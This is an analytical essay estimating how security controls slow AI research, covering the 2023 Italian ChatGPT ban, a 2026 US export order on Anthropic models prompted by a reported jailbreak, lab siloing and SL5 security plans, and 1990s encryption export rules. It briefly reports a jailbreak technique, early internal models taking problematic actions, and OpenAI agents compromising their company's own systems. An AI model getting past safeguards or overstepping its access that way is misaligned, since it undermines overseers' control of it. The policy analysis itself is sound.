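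A short delay could have a larger effect if it makes a new method miss the start of a training run. Better methods improve the next model only once the company has trained it with them. A delay therefore does no harm if the method is still ready before the run starts, but a method that arrives a week late may have to wait for the following run. The AI Futures Project added this training step to its forecasting model in August, and the change lowered the probability it gives to the fastest progress.

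Small slowdowns are also worrying because they compound. A slower company gets its next model later, so its staff work longer with the older one. Suppose a control reduces the pace by 9.4% at every stage. After a year, the company will be about 34 days behind where it would otherwise have been. With the 2.6% slowdown, it will be between nine and ten days behind.

The gap in days is the same whether or not AI progress is accelerating, but it represents more lost progress if it is. If the unrestricted pace would have doubled smoothly over the year, the last 34 days would have contained nearly 13% of the year's progress, so the restricted company would fall short by that amount rather than by 9.4%. The calculation slightly exaggerates compounding, because new chips arrive on the same dates in both cases.

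The calculation also ignores that ideas get harder to find, which helps the slower company because it still has easier ones left. Economists measure this with r, roughly the number of times AI software's efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. If r is above 1, gains from AI labour can more than offset the growing difficulty, and progress accelerates. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research, although a shortage of experiment compute could still prevent the acceleration. If those estimates are right, even a lead of a few weeks could become a large difference in capability.

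### When agents do most of the work

The 40% example treats AI as a tool that belongs to a particular researcher, which becomes less accurate as agents begin to start and manage work themselves. Suppose agents supply 90% of a company's labour without close direction, and people supply the other 10%. If 40% of the people then drop to a fallback that halves their output, the company loses only 2% of its labour. With a total labour gain of 4x, overall progress slows by about 1%.

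Restricting the agents' access would have a much larger effect. If a rule stopped them from running code on the main cluster or from using the internet, and this halved their output, the company would lose 45% of its labour and overall progress would slow by about 23%. In an automated company, a security team could restrict most human users without slowing research much, but it would have to choose the agents' permissions very carefully.

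People may still slow the work at this stage. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do. Better AI shrinks the human-only share, but the remaining tasks can still limit total output. A rule that requires a person to approve each experiment would make one such task permanently human-only. If agents could propose a thousand experiments a day and staff could check only a hundred, the number of reviewers would matter more than which model they used.

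The most damaging kind of restriction would also change over time. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI takes over coding first and research taste later. Once coding is fully automated, further improvements in it matter less because the company is short of compute for experiments. Agents that code more slowly would then delay research little, while agents that choose worse experiments would waste compute. The model leaves out the company's option to move towards research that needs more labour and fewer chips. If the company did so, losing agents would slow research more than the formula suggests.

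This change may come soon. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Anthropic has begun to publish measures of how well it can oversee and stop its agents and of how it divides its computing power. Regular figures of this kind would make it easier to estimate how much limiting agents slows research and how far experiment compute adjusts to a loss of labour.

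### What a single pace leaves out

Greenblatt's formula treats all research labour as interchangeable and reduces its results to one rate, so it leaves out changes in research direction.

The omission matters most when a control affects safety work more than other work. Suppose the 40% of staff who lose the newest model are the company's entire safety staff. In the high case, safety research would lose half its labour while work on making models more capable continued at full speed. The calculated slowdown would be 9% if safety staff were counted as part of the company's labour, and zero if they were left out.

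## Two sudden withdrawals of AI access

Governments have at least twice suddenly cut off large numbers of people from a leading AI tool. Italy blocked ChatGPT for most of April 2023, and in June 2026 the United States barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models. Economists measured the Italian ban's effect on programmers, but ChatGPT was then far weaker than today's agents. The American order affected staff at a leading AI company, but nobody appears to have published a measure of its effect on their research.

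### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On Friday, March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced that it would block ChatGPT starting the next day because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data to train its models. OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns, and ChatGPT returned in late April.

The ban came without warning and covered only Italy, so programmers in neighbouring countries could serve as a comparison. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed about 1,800 GitHub users in Italy and 6,400 in Austria and France. GitHub is a site where programmers store and share code, and it records the time of every change. They compared the Monday and Tuesday before the ban with the Monday and Tuesday after it. They then subtracted the change among Austrian and French users from the change among Italian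 users, to remove the effect of anything that influenced all three countries equally.

By this measure, Italians became about half as likely to publish a release, a packaged version of a program that others can install. The difference disappeared over the next three working days in the data. People in Italy also looked for ways around the ban. On the first working day, the share of Google searches about VPNs, which can hide a user's country from a website, was 52 percentage points higher than the economists estimated it would have been without the ban. The use of Tor bridges, hard-to-block entrances to an anonymity network, was about 9% higher over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that programmers had probably lost time finding a way back to ChatGPT and then worked as before.

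The 50% figure rests on narrow evidence. Only 2.4% of these users published a release on an average day, and the estimated fall was 1.2 percentage points. The fall appeared only among people who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Broader counts of the same people's activity showed no statistically significant change.

The economists later replaced the paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). It covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison group and looks at four working days on each side of the ban. Overall output did not change significantly, but Italians became about a third less likely to close an issue (a reported bug or request) on a given day. Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, became more productive. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first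 two working days, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners wrong answers that they failed to notice, though it may simply have distracted them.

Citing the Italian ban as evidence that losing AI halves programmers' output therefore means relying on a result that its authors have superseded. Even the better study is weak evidence about the effect of losing AI in 2026, because ChatGPT in April 2023 answered questions in a chat window and programmers had to copy out the code and run it themselves. Losing it meant losing advice, some of it bad, whereas a researcher who loses an agent today has to do the agent's work herself or leave it undone.

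Italian programmers also had good alternatives in GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard, and they could still reach ChatGPT through a VPN. Staff at an AI company could not use a VPN to get around their employer's access controls, but they would usually have a fallback model.

### The order of June 12

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, particularly for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

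At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. The company would need a licence to give either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to a person close to the company cited in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

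The order was legally new because it treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Under that view, a company could keep its weights behind an interface and let foreign staff send requests to the model. The June order required a licence even for the requests. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority.

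### The dispute over the jailbreak

The order came after researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reported a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. This worried the government because Fable 5 was Mythos 5 with safeguards added, and Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. If the safeguards failed, anyone with an account might have those abilities. An official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

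David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest account of the government's side, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in his AI newsletter. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused. He added that Anthropic had promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon and had asked for regulation, so the company could hardly call a failure of the safeguards unimportant. The government also feared that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

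Anthropic thought the jailbreak was trivial. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company said it had seen the technique expose only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard across the industry would stop new releases.

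Later tests supported Anthropic on the specific technique. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5.

These results don't show that a more serious jailbreak was unlikely. Mowshowitz pointed out that the UK's AI Security Institute had already demonstrated a substantial one and reported progress towards a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Mayer Brown also thought the government had a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence services, but knew of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds.

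The larger problem was that the control didn't match the risk. A jailbreak works equally well for an American user, so barring foreigners would not have fixed it. The order also covered Anthropic employees who didn't need a jailbreak because they worked on the model itself. The Irish Times quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown University as saying that export controls were very poorly suited for this, partly because they cut off allies who needed the models for cyber defence. Some observers suspected a political motive because Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court after refusing to allow certain military uses of its models. The administration said the two disputes were unrelated.

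### What Anthropic's staff could still use

The order barred Anthropic's foreign staff from both models, but accounts conflict on whether US citizens at the company kept access. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* describes an instruction to allow only US nationals access, which would let citizens on the staff keep using the models. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that Anthropic kept its foreign employees off the models and doesn't mention its other employees. Some commentators believed the company had suspended all internal use.

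Anthropic's statements don't settle the question. Its announcement referred to "all our customers" in one place and "all users" in another. According to a Reuters report carried by LBC, a spokesperson declined to comment on whether several prominent foreign-born employees would lose access. Employees who are citizens probably kept the models, because the order didn't bar them and a company can check its employees' nationality much more easily than its customers'.

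Everyone on the staff still had access to Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best unrestricted public model. It scored 45.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, compared with 53.3% for Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

Staff may also have had a much better fallback in Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had used internally since February. The company described Fable 5 as having similar capabilities to the preview, and said the order affected only two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A week after the order, some outside testers, including the networking company Cisco, still had access to the preview, according to *US Order Halts Global Access to Anthropic's AI Model* (2026) from WireByte, a minor outlet. If Anthropic's foreign researchers could also go back to Mythos Preview, they lost very little.

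The number of people affected is just as uncertain. Unsupported estimates online put the share of foreign nationals among Anthropic's staff at 30% to 70%, and the company publishes no figure. Just Security cites a finding that about 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in 2023. That group includes immigrants who have become citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people the order covered. If the letter used "foreign person" in its usual export-law sense, it also exempted permanent residents.

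A second letter, on June 26, partly lifted the controls. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic's foreign employees could again use Mythos 5 without a licence, as could approved organisations and their foreign employees. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies were approved. The legal bar on foreign staff using Mythos 5 had therefore lasted 14 days. Fable 5 remained under control, but this probably made little difference to researchers who could use Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards.

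The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, about 19 days after suspending it. By then the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and sent them to Opus 4.8 instead. As a result, outside researchers who relied on Fable 5 still couldn't use the best model for some of their work after the ban ended.

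### Days of progress lost

The slowdown formula gives a rough idea of what the order could have cost Anthropic. The low case again compares gains of 1.55x and 1.3x, and the high case the 4x and 2x from staff surveys. Multiplying the slowdown by 19 days gives the progress lost, measured in days at the company's normal pace:

| Share of research staff locked out | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
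| 30% | 0.4 days | 1.3 days |
| 40% | 0.5 days | 1.8 days |
| 70% | 0.9 days | 3.3 days |
| Everyone | 1.3 days | 4.9 days |

If 40% of staff were locked out, Anthropic lost between half a day and two days of progress. If all staff were locked out and the survey answers were accurate, it lost about five days. Even that would be short compared with the roughly seven weeks between successive leading models.

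The true loss may well be lower than the table suggests. Foreign staff could legally return to Mythos 5 after 14 days, which reduces the range for 40% to between about a third of a day and 1.3 days. The survey figures also compare Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, but by June staff could fall back on the newer Opus 4.8, so the gap was presumably smaller.

But the formula leaves out the disruption that a sudden order causes. Anthropic flew a senior technical team to Washington on the first weekend, and engineers who might otherwise have done other work had to build the new classifier. Nearly a week after the order, many employees still didn't understand the reasons for it, according to a New York Times report summarised by NDTV. One asked, "Does anyone know what to believe?" Some teams may also have had to wait for colleagues who had lost access. In the extreme case, where the whole company moves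 only as fast as its slowest team, losing the model for 40% of staff delays work as much as losing it for everyone, by about five days.

There seems to be no published measure of Anthropic's research output in those weeks, so nobody outside the company can check these estimates. *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company's account of the episode, doesn't mention staff use of the models or any delay to research. Anthropic did report that code output per person reached eight times its old level in the second quarter of 2026, but even if that average includes late June, it would hide most of a dip. The affected days made up about a fifth of the quarter, so if everyone's output had halved on those days, the quarterly average would have fallen by only about 10%.

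Anthropic could probably answer the question from its own records by comparing foreign staff with US citizens before and after June 12, as Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italians with their neighbours. If citizens did keep access, the two groups would be a better match than programmers in different countries, because they worked at the same company on similar projects. The comparison would still miss any effect on citizens who depended on their foreign colleagues.

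### Foreign researchers at other companies

Soon after the order, the policy analyst Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, noticed that it would keep some Anthropic employees from using the company's best models in their work. In a post that Mowshowitz quoted, he called it "plausibly (and to be clear, accidentally) the first regulation on recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI helps to build better AI. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported Ball's speculation that people worried about the dangers of AI, perhaps including some at Anthropic, might welcome the order because it could slow development.

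Ball was right that the order affected internal research, which rules on public releases usually don't cover. But it was a poor way to regulate recursive self-improvement, because it distinguished researchers by nationality rather than by what they were working on. If citizens kept access, any of them could have set hundreds of agents to work on Anthropic's next model. OpenAI's researchers could also continue as before, even though OpenAI's leading models had shown comparable capabilities.

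Officials had earlier suggested a similar rule barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models, and only industry objections kept it out of an executive order in early June, according to reporting by The Information that Just Security cites. The Financial Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* reports that in the days before the letter to Anthropic, companies had been trying to make sure foreign researchers could keep developing the most advanced models.

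The letter made this more urgent. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had argued forcefully with the government for its freedom to hire the best people from anywhere, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026). Yo Shavit, also at OpenAI, warned that unless something changed, colleagues on visas would probably lose access to internal models within a couple of months and be unable to do their jobs.

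A better-prepared company might not have to lock out all its foreign staff. Just Security recommends technology control plans, which defence contractors and chipmakers have used for decades to set out who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. Most employees would need only basic checks, but those who test models for dangerous capabilities or can move model weights would face closer vetting, and some might need a licence. If such a plan reduced the share of staff without the newest model from 40% to 5%, the slowdown in the high case would fall from about 9% to about 1%.

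But a plan helps only if the government accepts it, and the June order made no exception for employees whom Anthropic had vetted. The agreement that ended the dispute covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the government could still issue a similar order for any company's next model.

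## What labs, standards and forecasters say tight internal security costs

The June order was an outside restriction on Anthropic's staff, but AI companies also restrict their own staff, mainly to keep spies and rivals from copying their models and methods. They have described many of these controls, but none appears to have published a measurement of how much the controls slow research. OpenAI came closest with its account of the summer of 2026, when restrictions on its training service sharply reduced computing for reinforcement learning. Most other statements about the effect on research are expectations, and many come from people with a stake in the answer.

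### Controls already in use

OpenAI had siloed some projects by 2024. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company used "information tenting", letting only staff admitted to a project learn about it. While OpenAI was developing o1, its first reasoning model, people on the project had to check that a colleague was also on it before discussing it in shared office space. One person told the newspaper that employees at first knew either everything or nothing, and that the company later gave more people the specific information they needed.

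That account suggests the first version was awkward enough for OpenAI to loosen it. But OpenAI released an early version of o1 in September 2024, so a siloed group was able to finish an important project. Nobody outside the company knows whether an open group would have finished sooner.

Anthropic's best-documented controls mainly affect people who handle model weights. In May 2025, when it strengthened protections for the release of Claude Opus 4, it announced that two people had to approve access to weights. It also began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Anthropic said these limits had forced it to learn how information flowed out of its systems, which helped it detect attacks. It didn't say whether the controls hindered research, but a company announcing new safeguards has little reason to discuss their drawbacks.

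Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the company, for the first time, set aside 24 hours to review a model's alignment before giving an early version widely to staff. It wanted assurance that the model wouldn't damage internal systems. With the 4x and 2x gains from the staff surveys, the slowdown formula implies that a day spent on the older model loses about six hours of progress.

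The review caused little delay, but it may have been too short. Early internal versions of the model took a few problematic actions, and Anthropic found problems in its own safety processes after staff had used the model.

### Anthropic's next security tier

Anthropic has sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which become stricter as models become more dangerous. In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at the company, wrote that he didn't consider ASL-3 security a huge departure from familiar industry practice. ASL-4 security would have to stop all but the most sophisticated attacks by states, and he described it as roughly the most Anthropic could do "without heavily interfering with our research and deployment efforts".

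Bowman therefore expected security to become a heavy burden only above ASL-4. He was giving his own opinion, and warned that most people at Anthropic would disagree with at least a few of the essay's major points. He was a safety researcher, not a member of the security team, and wrote before agents did much of the company's work. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the level at which heavy security requirements begin, because stricter security could slow its research and sales.

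A commenter on *The Checklist* thought the plan would bring in the strongest protection too late. The commenter argued that a company needs at least Security Level 5, the top of RAND's scale, once AI makes capabilities research more than five times as productive. According to another comment in the discussion, such security would be a large burden on research, particularly if a company introduced it in a hurry, but companies would be selling much less to the public by then and so would have less business to disrupt.

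Anthropic has since loosened the link between these tiers and its research. In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, it dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short. If the next tier turns out to interfere heavily with research, the company no longer has to choose between accepting the interference and pausing. The policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports and updates its analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

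### The SL5 Standard

The most detailed plan for security above Bowman's limit comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach Security Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft of the group's requirements. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chips, and is meant for a company close to fully automating its AI research.

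The draft divides staff into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary employees to the custodians of model weights. Everyone fills in a private version of the form the US government uses for background checks. Investigators also interview people at the top two levels and their references. Staff at level 3 and above must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at level 4 and above must also give notice of travel, and those at level 5 face restrictions after they leave the company.

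The protected computer network may exist only inside Red Zones, which follow US government standards for rooms that hold sensitive intelligence. They have soundproofed walls, shielding against radio signals and no windows unless safety codes require them. Nobody may use a wireless device or make a video call there. Only level 5 staff may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Read literally, the escort rule requires every researcher on the network to have either a weight custodian's clearance or a constant escort, which could easily make it the most disruptive rule in the draft.

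The network has no connection to the internet. Smaller Weight Enclaves inside it hold the protected models, and hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclaves. Code and data from outside must stay in a separate area until software has screened them for attacks, and people review at least a sample of what the software flags.

Thiergart and colleagues try to preserve productivity by keeping most experiments out of the enclaves. Training a protected model or studying its internals requires direct access to the weights, so this work takes place inside, where staff may run only tested and cryptographically signed code and may not code interactively. Elsewhere on the network, a protected model can write experiments and run them in confined environments without full human review. To save bandwidth, it can also send out a high-level plan for a less capable model to carry out.

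The researcher who wanted to remove duplicate problems could therefore test her filter on small models almost as she does now, but her agent would have to wait for screening before using a new open-source library. If the idea were used in a full-scale run and the run crashed overnight, someone would have to test and sign any change to the code before the run could continue.

Tight security may also limit how a company can combine its chips. Each enclave must stay in one building, and staff would have to carry large data transfers between enclaves on encrypted storage. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train a model across several sites. They suggest a speculative alternative, reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange updates once a day on physical media. Greenblatt estimates that larger training runs account for about a third of AI progress,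 so a company might lose more progress from being unable to combine its sites than from slower researchers.

The draft gives no figure for lost productivity. Its contributors included OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, who had practical knowledge of the problem, though contributing didn't imply endorsement. But the Task Force exists to make this level of security achievable, so it has a reason to present it as workable. AI companies have the opposite incentive. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a field-wide agenda, notes that each added layer of protection costs much more, while many of the benefits go to society rather than the company. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), Mitch, Malone and colleagues compared four ways of raising security and judged that government-enforced standards would protect models best but burden the industry most.

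The burden could be greater if companies start late. The Task Force wants companies to be able to switch on the full protections within six months of deciding to. On its web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it says it expects automated AI research to arrive before companies can do this if they continue on their present path. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027, at least a year before the Task Force's target. A company that waited until then would have to put up buildings and vet staff when delay would do the most harm.

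### Why secrets are harder to guard than weights

A company can put its model weights behind an interface, but it can't do the same with a training method, because the people who apply or improve the method have to understand it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that such knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and memories. Experts at the workshop held for the paper warned that even a very important idea could leak through an overheard phone call.

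*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the "AI 2027" scenario, compares a thief who needs one kilobyte of secrets a month with one who needs two terabytes of weights. The second amount is two billion times the first, although Dean describes the ratio as about a million.

The main defence is to limit how many people know each secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND defined five security levels for secrets, matched to the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. They illustrated the levels with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data. Another team has found a recipe that greatly reduces the computing needed for training, and Chen wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

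| Level | How Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | She opens the other team's files and reads the full recipe, as any employee could. |
| 2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who shares a summary. |
| 3 | The person in charge of the recipe authorises a summary that leaves out its techniques and settings. A monitoring system logs the transfer. |
| 4 | Two people approve the request. Chen's copy carries a unique marker, and software tracks any document she bases on it. |
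| 5 | She doesn't know who works on the recipe. An administrative office forwards her question, two researchers write a summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people supervise its transfer on removable storage. |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect little burden at levels 1 and 2 and noticeable constraints at level 3, while levels 4 and 5 would probably reshape the whole organisation. At level 4, staff need approval for some foreign travel, must disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure, and may work remotely only from approved locations. Level 5 bans remote work on the secrets, and some staff might have to live on site.

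These descriptions probably understate how much level 2 hinders research. Chen already can't see the recipe at level 2, and the higher levels mostly make the summary slower and less detailed. A summary answers the question she asked, but it may leave out something that only she would have recognised as important. For example, if the recipe worked only because the old training data was full of near-copies, Chen might remove them without knowing that the recipe depended on them. That mistake wouldn't be counted as time spent on security.

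The evidence behind the levels comes mostly from security specialists. Of the 20 experts at the May 2025 workshop, one had expertise in AI research and one in AI safety. The participants disagreed strongly about whether the protection from some measures would justify the lost productivity. Those who wanted strong security generally accepted that the loss would be large. Agreement on this from both sides makes a large loss more credible, but it doesn't show how large. The workshop also took place well before agents did as much research work as they do now.

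### The AI 2027 staffing forecast

Dean expects companies to tighten access drastically once AI does most of the research. He counts the employees who may see more than a tenth of the most useful 20 kilobytes of secrets from the past month. At the leading US company, he estimates about 1,000 such employees in 2024 and about 2,000 through 2026. He expects siloing and firing to cut the number to 200 in 2027 and to around 100 by the end of that year. He thinks the 200 would probably still include at least one spy or person acting under coercion.

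Dean gives two main reasons for the fall: governments become more involved after China steals a model's weights, and automated research "allows frontier companies to heavily silo their staff". The second reason implies that a company loses little by keeping most of its staff out of the work if agents do it.

The slowdown formula supports this in principle. Suppose a company with a labour gain of 4x cuts off 90% of its research staff, who then contribute nothing. If staff working with AI supply all the labour, overall progress slows by nearly 60%. If agents working largely alone supply 90% of the labour, it slows by only about 4%. Both figures are probably too high, because the company would keep its best people and could give the others different work, but correcting for this would not close the gap between them.

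But AI agents also need access to secrets to do their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants and automated research systems may reveal one team's secrets to someone on another. A company could prevent this by confining each agent to one compartment, but the siloing would then restrict the agents as well as the staff, and it would no longer be a small burden on research. If the company instead gave some agents access to everything, those agents would become the best targets for a spy.

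The forecast of 200 people concerns 2027, so it can't be tested yet. Dean's account of the years before that already looks incomplete. He thought US companies were unlikely to change office and employee security significantly through 2026, but OpenAI had siloed o1 while AI still did little of the company's research. Fear of leaks was apparently enough reason to silo at least one project.

Automation has since advanced, and by August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. Yet no company has announced a cut in access close to the scale Dean describes. When the June order raised the prospect of losing foreign staff, OpenAI argued that it should be free to hire from anywhere, which suggests it still considered people valuable. That summer, OpenAI placed its strictest known controls on its agents, after they had compromised its own systems.

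### Who learns about a result

AI companies have published almost nothing about how siloing affects research direction, so its effects can so far only be inferred. The simplest effect is repeated work. If two teams each choose 50 ideas at random from the same list of 100 and can't compare notes, on average they will both test 25 of the ideas and leave another 25 untested. Managers who can see both teams' choices could prevent most of this, but failed experiments are easy to leave out of a summary. Some repetition is useful, since two teams that can't copy each other may find different solutions or expose a result that doesn't hold up.

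The effect on safety research depends on whether safety staff have access to the restricted work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a company might separate its existing capabilities from its future research directions. Safety researchers with access only to the existing capabilities would be preparing tests for models the company already had, and might not learn about a new training method until it had been used to train the next model. Anthropic's 24-hour review shows that a company can instead have a model examined before most staff may use it.

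The SL5 Standard could put safety researchers at a disadvantage even if they had full clearance. Those who study a model's internals need its weights, so they would have to work inside the enclave, without interactive coding, while a colleague who only wanted the model to write experiments could stay outside. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest saving bandwidth by removing a model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, so researchers who read that reasoning for signs of deception would have to do so inside. The rules would also affect training, which takes place in the enclave, but they could make some of the main methods of safety research slower than ordinary use of the model.

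Siloing also reduces the number of people who can object to an experiment. If only five colleagues can read about it, its flaws are more likely to be missed. If it is dangerous, someone who would try to stop it is less likely to find out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection from level 2 upwards, but employees can report only what they can see. A company could reduce this problem by giving a few independent reviewers access to every compartment, though each reviewer would then know enough to be a target for recruitment by spies.

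## What encryption controls did to products, research and security

AI companies' internal controls are too new to have produced much evidence of their effects. US controls on encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, lasted for decades and mostly ended in 2000. Enough time has passed to see how they affected software companies, academic cryptographers and the security of ordinary websites.

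### Encryption as a weapon

Until the end of 1996, the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, under the same export rules as missiles. To sell it abroad, a company needed a licence from the State Department, which took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency that intercepts and decodes foreign communications. People inside the country could use any encryption they liked. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study requested by Congress, called the export controls a pillar of national policy. It also found them increasingly controversial, because they set the needs of intelligence against those of American businesses.

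From 1992, software companies could usually get quick approval to export products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key is a string of 40 ones and zeros, so it has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and an eavesdropper can simply try them all. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 workstations to test 100 billion keys an hour. Trying every 40-bit key at that speed takes 11 hours, and he found the right one in three and a half. A year later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tested about 90 billion keys a second. Each extra bit doubles the work:

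| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at 90 billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^20 years |

The government relaxed the rules in steps. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's ordinary export rules. Companies could then export 56-bit products if they promised to build a way for the authorities to recover keys. The government dropped that condition in 1998, and in January 2000 it let companies sell retail products of any strength to most countries after a single review.

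### One weak product for everyone

A company could sell strong encryption at home and a weak version abroad, as Netscape did with its web browser, which had a 128-bit American edition and a 40-bit international one. But anyone who wanted to download the American edition had to show that they were in the country, and many Americans didn't bother. Other companies avoided the cost of maintaining two products by selling the weak one everywhere. The National Research Council noted that the export rules had in this way weakened encryption inside the United States, where no law limited its strength.

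Lotus, whose Notes software handled email for large organisations, tried a compromise in 1996. Its export version used 64-bit keys but attached 24 of the bits to each message in a form that only the NSA could read, which left the NSA 40 bits to search instead of the 64 that anyone else faced. In 1997 a Swedish newspaper reported that the country's parliament and tax authority were using the software, apparently without knowing this.

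Foreign buyers had a growing number of alternatives to American encryption products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (1999), a survey by Lance Hoffman of George Washington University and colleagues, counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 22% more than a year and a half earlier. At least 167 of them used strong encryption. The survey does not show how much foreign buyers bought or whether the controls caused the growth. Online commerce was expanding quickly, and foreign companies would have written some of these products anyway. One of Hoffman's co-authors also worked for Network Associates, an American company that sold encryption and stood to gain from looser rules.

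Some American companies had the work done abroad. RSA Data Security, a leading encryption company, opened an Australian subsidiary in 1999 and hired two local programmers who had written a free encryption library called SSLeay. Network Associates used an exemption for printed matter to sell PGP, its email encryption program, abroad. A Swiss company built the international version from source code sold in a set of books. American companies kept some of their foreign sales this way, but the expertise built up outside the reach of US rules. Volunteers turned SSLeay into OpenSSL, which later became the most common encryption software on web servers.

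The cost of all this is much harder to estimate. A lobbying group of computer company chief executives warned that the industry could lose as much as $60 billion in revenue by 2000. The National Research Council thought that companies were losing at least a few hundred million dollars a year in sales. The two figures don't cover quite the same thing, and the Council's was only a minimum. But the executives were campaigning against the controls and had a strong incentive to choose pessimistic assumptions, so their estimate is better read as advocacy than as a measurement.

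### The Clipper chip

The Clinton administration also tried to let strong encryption spread while keeping the ability to read encrypted communications. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls with 80-bit keys. Each chip had its own built-in key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data containing that call's key, encrypted with the built-in key. Police with legal authority could collect the two halves, decrypt the block and listen to the call.

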